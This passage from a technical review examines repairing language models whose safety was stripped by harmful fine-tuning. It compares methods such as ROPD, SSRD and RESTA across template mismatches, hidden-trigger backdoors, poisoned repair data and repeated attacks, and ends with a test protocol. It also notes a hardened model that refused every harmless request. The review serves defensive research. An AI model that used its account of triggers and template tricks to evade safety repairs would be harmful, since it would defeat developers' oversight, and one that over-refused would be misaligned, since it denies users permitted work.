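A defender who cannot identify the original model might use a different one as the safety teacher. Copying weights between unrelated models would be meaningless, but their predictions can be compared. Shang and colleagues distilled SafeLM-1.7B into Llama-3-8B. The two models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first matched up the stretches of text that the tokens cover. After harmless fine-tuning, the Llama model's attack success rate was 11.9%, compared with 16.7% without distillation. They started from a base model, so it is unknown whether this would repair an attacked one.

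Several methods from 2026 need no second model, because the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that gets extra help. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, give the copy extra text about safety and have it score the student's answers. They found that the training mostly changed the early tokens, where the model decides whether to comply, and that it preserved reasoning better than off-policy training did. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, add a refusal direction to the copy's activations, which makes it refuse everything. They then train the student on 100 harmful prompts, comparing it with the teacher only on the 50 tokens most closely tied to refusing. This reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate from 4.6% to 1.5% without lowering its average score on general tests. *Adversarial Self-Distillation*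 (2026) shows the teacher a harmful request and the student a disguised version of it, to make the model more resistant to such disguises.

These three methods strengthen models that already refuse most harmful requests. Using them for repair would require an attacked model that still refuses when given help, such as a safety instruction in the system prompt. Many attacked models probably do, since such an instruction prevented most of the harmful answers in Tan and colleagues' tests. Someone who has only the attacked model could try distilling its behaviour with the instruction into the weights, but a teacher that still complies with some harmful requests would pass on some of those failures.

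The teacher should stay frozen. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models that learned repeatedly from their own latest version. They gradually became highly compliant with harmful requests, while their ability to follow ordinary instructions did not decline. Models trained on the first teacher's answers instead became slightly less compliant. ROPD and SSRD avoid the problem because their targets come from fixed models.

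## Does a repaired model stay safe outside the test it passed?

A repaired model does not always stay safe outside the test it passed. When Guo and colleagues changed only the template around each request, the attack success rates of five repaired Llama 2 models rose by 11 to 30 percentage points. The same change raised the rate by 17 points for the original model, which had not been harmfully fine-tuned, so even a good repair can bring back the original's weaknesses along with its refusals. There is less evidence on hidden triggers and repeated attacks. Published results for the same repair also conflict, partly because researchers use different questions, templates and starting models.

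### Repairing under the wrong template

Guo and colleagues used three templates: a minimal one, the model's native chat template, and one designed by the attacker. They stored each example as a plain request and answer, and added a template only when training or testing a model. This let them choose the templates for the attack, the repair and the test separately.

The defender may not know which template the attacker used, because a finished model or adapter contains only weights. Testing with a different template can miss much of the damage. After an attack under the minimal template, Llama 2 answered 62.7% of harmful questions under that template but 26.6% under the native one.

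The wrong template can also misdirect the repair. Several methods compute activations or gradients from harmful prompts, and the template supplies the last tokens of each prompt. Cao and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests become harder to tell apart mainly at those tokens, so a repair that uses different ones may correct the wrong thing.

The table shows results for attacked Llama 2 SQL models when the repair template differed from the attacker's. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, then the percentage of its SQL queries that were an exact match. Before repair, under the attacker's template, the models gave harmful answers to 62% to 65% of the harmful questions, and 60% to 61% of their queries were an exact match.

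| Repair | Minimal attack, native repair | Custom attack, native repair | Native attack, minimal repair | Custom attack, minimal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPD | 2.1 / 59.6 | 2.3 / 61.2 | 28.3 / 56.6 | 19.3 / 48.9 |
| SSRD | 2.1 / 23.9 | 3.3 / 59.0 | 46.3 / 48.1 | 40.6 / 9.9 |
| Soft-SFT | 5.9 / 36.9 | 5.1 / 37.2 | 49.9 / 0.0 | 49.6 / 24.5 |
| RESTA | 2.3 / 37.4 | 47.6 / 57.5 | 53.1 / 3.6 | 66.9 / 7.8 |
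| Selective weight restoration | 8.4 / 57.0 | 84.0 / 57.2 | 28.9 / 41.1 | 19.4 / 19.1 |
| *Original model* | *1.7 / 0.0* | *1.7 / 0.0* | *18.6 / 0.0* | *18.6 / 0.0* |

RESTA's attack success rate ranged from 2.3% to 66.9%. In both of its repairs under the minimal template, the model still answered more than half of the harmful questions and lost almost all of its SQL skill. SSRD did well on safety under the native template, but in one case the model lost more than half of its SQL score. ROPD was the most consistent method. The repair may not have caused its lowest SQL score, 48.9%, because ROPD's student copies the attacked model's task predictions under the repair template. The attacked model had learned SQL under a different template and may have scored no better under this one.

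The other two models showed similar swings. Under mismatched minimal templates, RESTA left Qwen2.5-7B answering 63.9% to 66.4% of harmful questions, with SQL scores of 6.0% to 10.2%. ROPD left it answering 22.6% to 28.4%, no worse than the original model's 29.6% under the minimal template, with SQL scores of about 56%. After a custom attack on Gemma 2 9B, selective restoration under the native template cut harmful answers to 0.1% but also cut the SQL score to 1.7%. That model would have passed a test of harmful answers alone, despite being nearly useless for SQL.

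Guo and colleagues recommend repairing under the native template because ROPD then did well whichever template the attacker had used. However, their main comparison tested every model under its repair template, and an attacker would go back to the attack template. They did test ROPD under the attack template after an attack under the native template and a repair under the minimal one. The model answered 35.6% of harmful questions under the native template, where the original model answers 1.7%, and 28.3% under the minimal template. Increasing the repair data from 1,500 to 6,500 examples lowered the 35.6% only to 26.0%. The recommendation is less well supported than it looks because the main comparison does not include the opposite case, a native repair tested under the custom template that the attacker had used.

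Template mismatch doesn't explain every failure in these experiments, because two methods still failed when the templates matched. After the custom attack, the researchers also repaired the model using the attacker's own template, which a real defender wouldn't have. ROPD reduced harmful answers to 0.4% and kept the SQL score at 61.8%. With RESTA, 62.1% of answers were still harmful and the SQL score was 59.3%. With selective restoration, the figures were 87.0% and 56.9%.

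### Changing the template after a successful repair

After a repaired model passes its test, someone may prompt it with a template that the defender didn't use. Guo and colleagues tested Llama 2 models under all three templates after the models had been attacked and repaired under the native one. As before, each cell shows the rate of harmful answers and then the SQL score. The last column shows the most by which the repaired model's rate of harmful answers exceeded the original's under the same template, in percentage points.

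| Model | Native | Custom | Minimal | Largest excess over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPD | 2.4 / 62.6 | 0.9 / 62.1 | 19.7 / 59.8 | 1.1 |
| SSRD | 3.1 / 58.2 | 1.1 / 57.5 | 22.3 / 45.8 | 3.7 |
| RESTA | 6.3 / 60.0 | 0.6 / 58.4 | 24.1 / 35.1 | 5.5 |
| Soft-SFT | 6.3 / 35.8 | 5.9 / 0.0 | 36.4 / 0.1 | 17.8 |
| Selective weight restoration | 30.9 / 58.8 | 2.3 / 56.3 | 42.3 / 29.7 | 29.2 |
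| *Original model* | *1.7 / 0.0* | *0.9 / 0.0* | *18.6 / 0.0* | |

The researchers conclude that current repairs work only under some prompts and do not make a lasting change to the weights. But the original model was also safe only under some prompts. ROPD's rise from 2.4% to 19.7% is almost entirely due to the original's own weakness. Under the minimal template, the repaired model answered only about eight more of the 700 questions than the original did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Soft-SFT and selective restoration, however, left damage that the original never had.

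A better realignment method can't be expected to fix the 18.6%, because that figure reflects behaviour that realignment restores. The developer would need stronger safety training or a way to prevent people from using the minimal template. A company that hosts the model can add the native markers on its own servers, but anyone running a copy of the model file can use any template.

An unfamiliar template can make a model more or less safe. The repaired Llama 2 models were all safer under the custom template than under the native one, but Gemma 2 9B was less safe. Even before any attack, it answered 2.4% of harmful questions under the native template and 49.9% under the custom one. After Gemma was attacked and then repaired with ROPD under the custom template, it answered 9.3%, so a repaired model can end up much safer than the original model that served as its safety teacher.

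### Hidden triggers and poisoned repair examples

An attacker can add a phrase, called a trigger, to some of the harmful training requests so that the model behaves worst when the phrase appears. Zhang, He and colleagues trained three models this way and repaired each with their single refusal, which did not contain the trigger. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Original | Attacked, no trigger | Attacked, with trigger | Repaired, no trigger | Repaired, with trigger |
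|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.4 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 45.5 | 82.4 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 58.2 | 92.7 | 9.1 | 10.6 |

Llama 3.1 is the best example of the danger, because an ordinary safety test would have found a 12.4% success rate and missed the 92.7% rate with the trigger. The harmful behavior was easier to detect in Mistral and Qwen, which answered about half of the requests even without the trigger. After the repair, adding the trigger raised the success rate by at most 2.7 points, or nine requests out of 330.

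This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of trigger and one repair method. An attacker's custom template works much like a long trigger, and RESTA and selective restoration both failed against one on Llama 2. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the single-refusal repair also failed after mixed attacks with no trigger, and Llama 3.1 still gave unsafe answers to more than half of harmful requests.

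An attacker who knows how the defender will repair the model could prepare for it. Zhang, He and colleagues published the question they use for repair, so they tested an attack that paired that question with a harmful answer and added 100 other harmful pairs. The repair still reduced the success rate to 0.0% on Llama, 16.4% on Mistral and 10.3% on Qwen, almost the same as without the poisoned example. One copy of the question was apparently too little to interfere with ten rounds of training on the refusal. The test doesn't show how well the repair would work against an attacker who prepared more thoroughly.

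Another attack used training examples that begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. A repair that restores only the opening words would do nothing for a model attacked this way. After the repair, the success rates were 0.0%, 19.2% and 11.0%. A further attack added misleading text after each harmful answer, and the rates after repair were 0.0%, 22.8% and 11.6%. Mistral's 22.8% is higher than its usual 16% to 17% after repair, but slightly below the original model's rate.

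### Attacking the repaired model again

A repair doesn't prevent a second attack. Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked and repaired Llama 3.1 five times in a row, using ORPO for both. Every attack used the same 390 harmful questions, and every repair used the same 950 safety examples. The repairs kept working, but both the attacks and the repairs gradually became less effective. The model tended to be less harmful after each attack than after the previous one, and more harmful after each repair than after the previous one. Its general ability declined modestly.

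The researchers suggest that traces of earlier rounds remain in the model. Each round trains a new adapter and merges it into the weights without removing the earlier ones. The researchers expect the scores to level off eventually, as scores seemed to when the repairs used other datasets. A provider can avoid this accumulation by starting every customer's job from a stored copy of the original model, but someone who adopts a model with an unknown history cannot.

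In Gong and colleagues' shorter, three-round test of SSRD, later attacks also did somewhat less damage. Both experiments measured how harmful the repaired model was after each attack had finished, but not how quickly it broke. No published test appears to compare the number of updates needed to break a repaired model with the number needed to break the original.

The nearest recent evidence comes from models hardened in advance. *INSEP* (2026) is mainly about abliteration, which removes refusals by editing the weights directly, but includes a short test of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B. After 100 training steps, every hardened model's harm score was within 0.07 of the undefended model's. The researchers left harmful fine-tuning out of their main evaluation because every defence failed about equally against it. Under the strongest abliteration attack, the same defences differed by 0.83,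 so a defence that works well against one kind of tampering may give almost no protection against another.

There is little reason to expect an ordinary repair to last longer than specially designed hardening. Repairs aim to restore the original model's behaviour, and Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of an original Llama 2 model in about six updates. Repair with a single refusal makes only ten small updates to the weights, so they probably stay close to those of the attacked model. A second attack could then be even quicker than the first, although attacks in later rounds were slightly weaker, which is some evidence against this.

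### Why studies of the same repair disagree

A model's score can change greatly depending on which harmful questions it is asked. Yang and colleagues tested the same models on three sets of harmful questions, BeaverTails, HEx-PHI and CATQA. The table shows the percentage of each set that the models answered harmfully.

| Model | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | CATQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, attacked with SQL data | 59.6 | 94.5 | 96.0 |
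| Llama 2 7B, repaired | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 11.7 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Mistral 7B, attacked with toxicity data | 56.4 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| Mistral 7B, repaired | 14.6 | 47.3 | 36.7 |

An attack with a moderate success rate on BeaverTails succeeds almost every time on HEx-PHI. Zhang, He and colleagues used HEx-PHI, so their success rates above 90% don't prove that their attacks were stronger than ones that score 60% on other benchmarks. The choice of questions can also change how well a repair appears to work. The repaired Mistral model was nearly as safe as the original on CATQA but 12 points worse on HEx-PHI.

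Published harmful rates for selective restoration seem to conflict even more. Yang and colleagues report an average of 1.74%, which includes models trained on clean data, while Guo and colleagues report rates of up to 87.0% in a later comparison. The results are easier to compare for the Llama 2 models that both teams fine-tuned on SQL and 1,500 BeaverTails pairs. After selective restoration, the harmful rate for these models was 0.1% in Yang's study and 30.9% in Guo's, where the attack, repair and test all used the native template.

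Both experiments trained LoRA adapters on a model stored in 4 bits and tested it on 700 BeaverTails questions. They used different judges but got similar rates for the attacked models (59.5% and 62.1%) and the originals (0.0% and 1.7%), so the difference in judges is unlikely to explain the 31-point gap after the repair. However, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that two judges can report the same overall rate and still disagree about individual answers.

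The attacked models were probably different. The first study's model matched the reference query on 80.0% of SQL questions and the second study's on 61.1%, which suggests different training settings or test data. The rest of the gap could come from the templates or from how each team ran the repair, but the published numbers aren't enough to separate these causes.

The 87.0% is even harder to explain. Under that template, the attacked model answered 65.0% of harmful questions and the original model answered 0.9%, so copying weights from the safe model made the attacked one more harmful. A mixture of two models' weights can behave unlike either model. Unsuitable settings are also a plausible cause, since Guo and colleagues kept each rival method's published settings. RESTA's published settings, for example, had worked poorly for Yang and colleagues.

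The result of a repair also depends on the strength of the attack. Zhang, He and colleagues report 2.1% for selective restoration on Llama 2, which looks close to the results from the method's developers. But they repaired a model that had been fine-tuned on SQL alone, so there was much less damage to undo.

Antidote's results are easier to reconcile. The useful quantity is the share of the damage that the repair removed:

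$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{ASR}(M_a) - \text{ASR}(M_r)}{\text{ASR}(M_a) - \text{ASR}_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The baseline in the first two rows of the table is the same model fine-tuned on clean data. In the last row, where the fine-tuning data was already clean, the baseline is the original model.

| Test of Antidote | Before repair | After repair | Baseline | Share of damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
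| Huang and colleagues, film reviews | 79.4% | 64.6% | 52.3% | 55% |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 67.0% | 35.3% | 5.2% | 51% |
| Zhang, He and colleagues, SQL | 15.4% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 30% |

Antidote removed about the same share of the damage in both tests, though this amounted to more than twice as many percentage points in the second. The film-review model was weakly aligned before the attack, so it had less safety to lose. The 30% in the last row may reflect a different kind of damage, caused by harmless data.

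Chance adds to the disagreement. When Akram and colleagues repeated their VaccineBooster run, its score on their measure of resilience rose from 72.0 to 81.0. Booster alone scored 82.0, so its lead shrank from ten points to one. With ten prompts, even the difference between five refusals and two isn't statistically significant (p = 0.35). *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) also reports surprisingly large differences in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. Most comparisons of repairs report one run per method, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better.

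### What the tests rarely measure

Refusing harmless requests can make a repaired model look safer than it is, but few repair studies check for this. In an extreme example from *INSEP*, one hardened model had a low harm score after an abliteration attack because it refused every harmless request too. Selective restoration might sometimes cause a milder form of this. Yang and colleagues attacked Mistral with 100 harmful examples and no task data, then repaired it. The repaired model answered 1.8% of HEx-PHI requests, compared with 35.5% for the original model. Their five general tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics and programming, don't measure whether the repaired model also refuses more harmless requests.

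The tests above also consist of single requests. In real use, a harmful request may come after a long series of ordinary ones, when the conversation already contains many examples of the model complying. If the model was repaired using only the start of conversations, the repair might not carry over to these later requests.

Agents can also cause harm through actions. A model that writes and runs its own SQL queries could copy or delete private records without producing any text that a judge would flag. Harmful requests phrased as ordinary tasks should be tested separately, especially after ROPD, because its student learns to imitate the attacked model on database questions.

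Most of the evidence comes from models with 2 to 13 billion weights. Yang and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion, and Zhang, He and colleagues also repaired Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.1. These experiments provide little evidence about current large models, which often write out long reasoning before they answer. A repair that mainly makes a model likely to start with "I cannot" may work differently when the model writes hundreds of words of reasoning before its answer.

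### A minimal test protocol

A defender can catch most of these failures with a modest set of tests before deploying a repaired model.

1. Test the original, attacked and repaired models together, with the same questions, judge and settings. The original shows how much safety there was to restore. The attacked model shows whether the test can detect the damage, because a test that the attacked model passes is no evidence of a successful repair.

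2. Use at least two sets of harmful questions that played no part in the repair, with 300 or more questions in each. If a model answers none of $n$ questions harmfully, its true rate on similar questions could still be about $3/n$, which is 1% for 300 questions.

3. Repeat the test under the native template, a minimal template and an unfamiliar system prompt, plus any system prompts in the fine-tuning data. Report the worst excess over the original, where $T$ is the template:

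$$\max_T \big[\text{ASR}_T(M_r) - \text{ASR}_T(M_0)\big].$$

Evaluators should also report the repaired model's highest rate. If the original model is just as bad under the template that produced it, developers should block the template or strengthen the model's safety training.

4. Look for phrases that recur in suspicious training examples, and add them to the harmful test questions. Without the training data, a defender can't rule out a hidden trigger.

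5. Judge complete answers, since a model can refuse in its first sentence and comply in the next. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends recording the judge's version and instructions, comparing its verdicts with independent labels, and checking that it gives the same verdict when it sees an answer again. Label at least 100 answers by hand, including some from each model.

6. Measure the task skill with a strict metric under the same templates, and count refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the 250 in XSTest. Read some of the answers as well, because incoherent text can pass a safety test.

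7. Run the repair three times with different random seeds and report all three results. If they disagree about whether the model is safe enough, the repair isn't reliable enough to use without testing each new model thoroughly.

8. Test the model in the way people will use it. For a chatbot, place harmful requests late in long conversations. For an agent, check its actions in a sandbox, including harmful requests that look like its normal work.

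9. If other people can fine-tune the repaired model, attack a private copy with a small harmful dataset and count the updates until its refusals fail. Do the same to the original for comparison, and repeat steps 1 to 6 after every later fine-tuning job.
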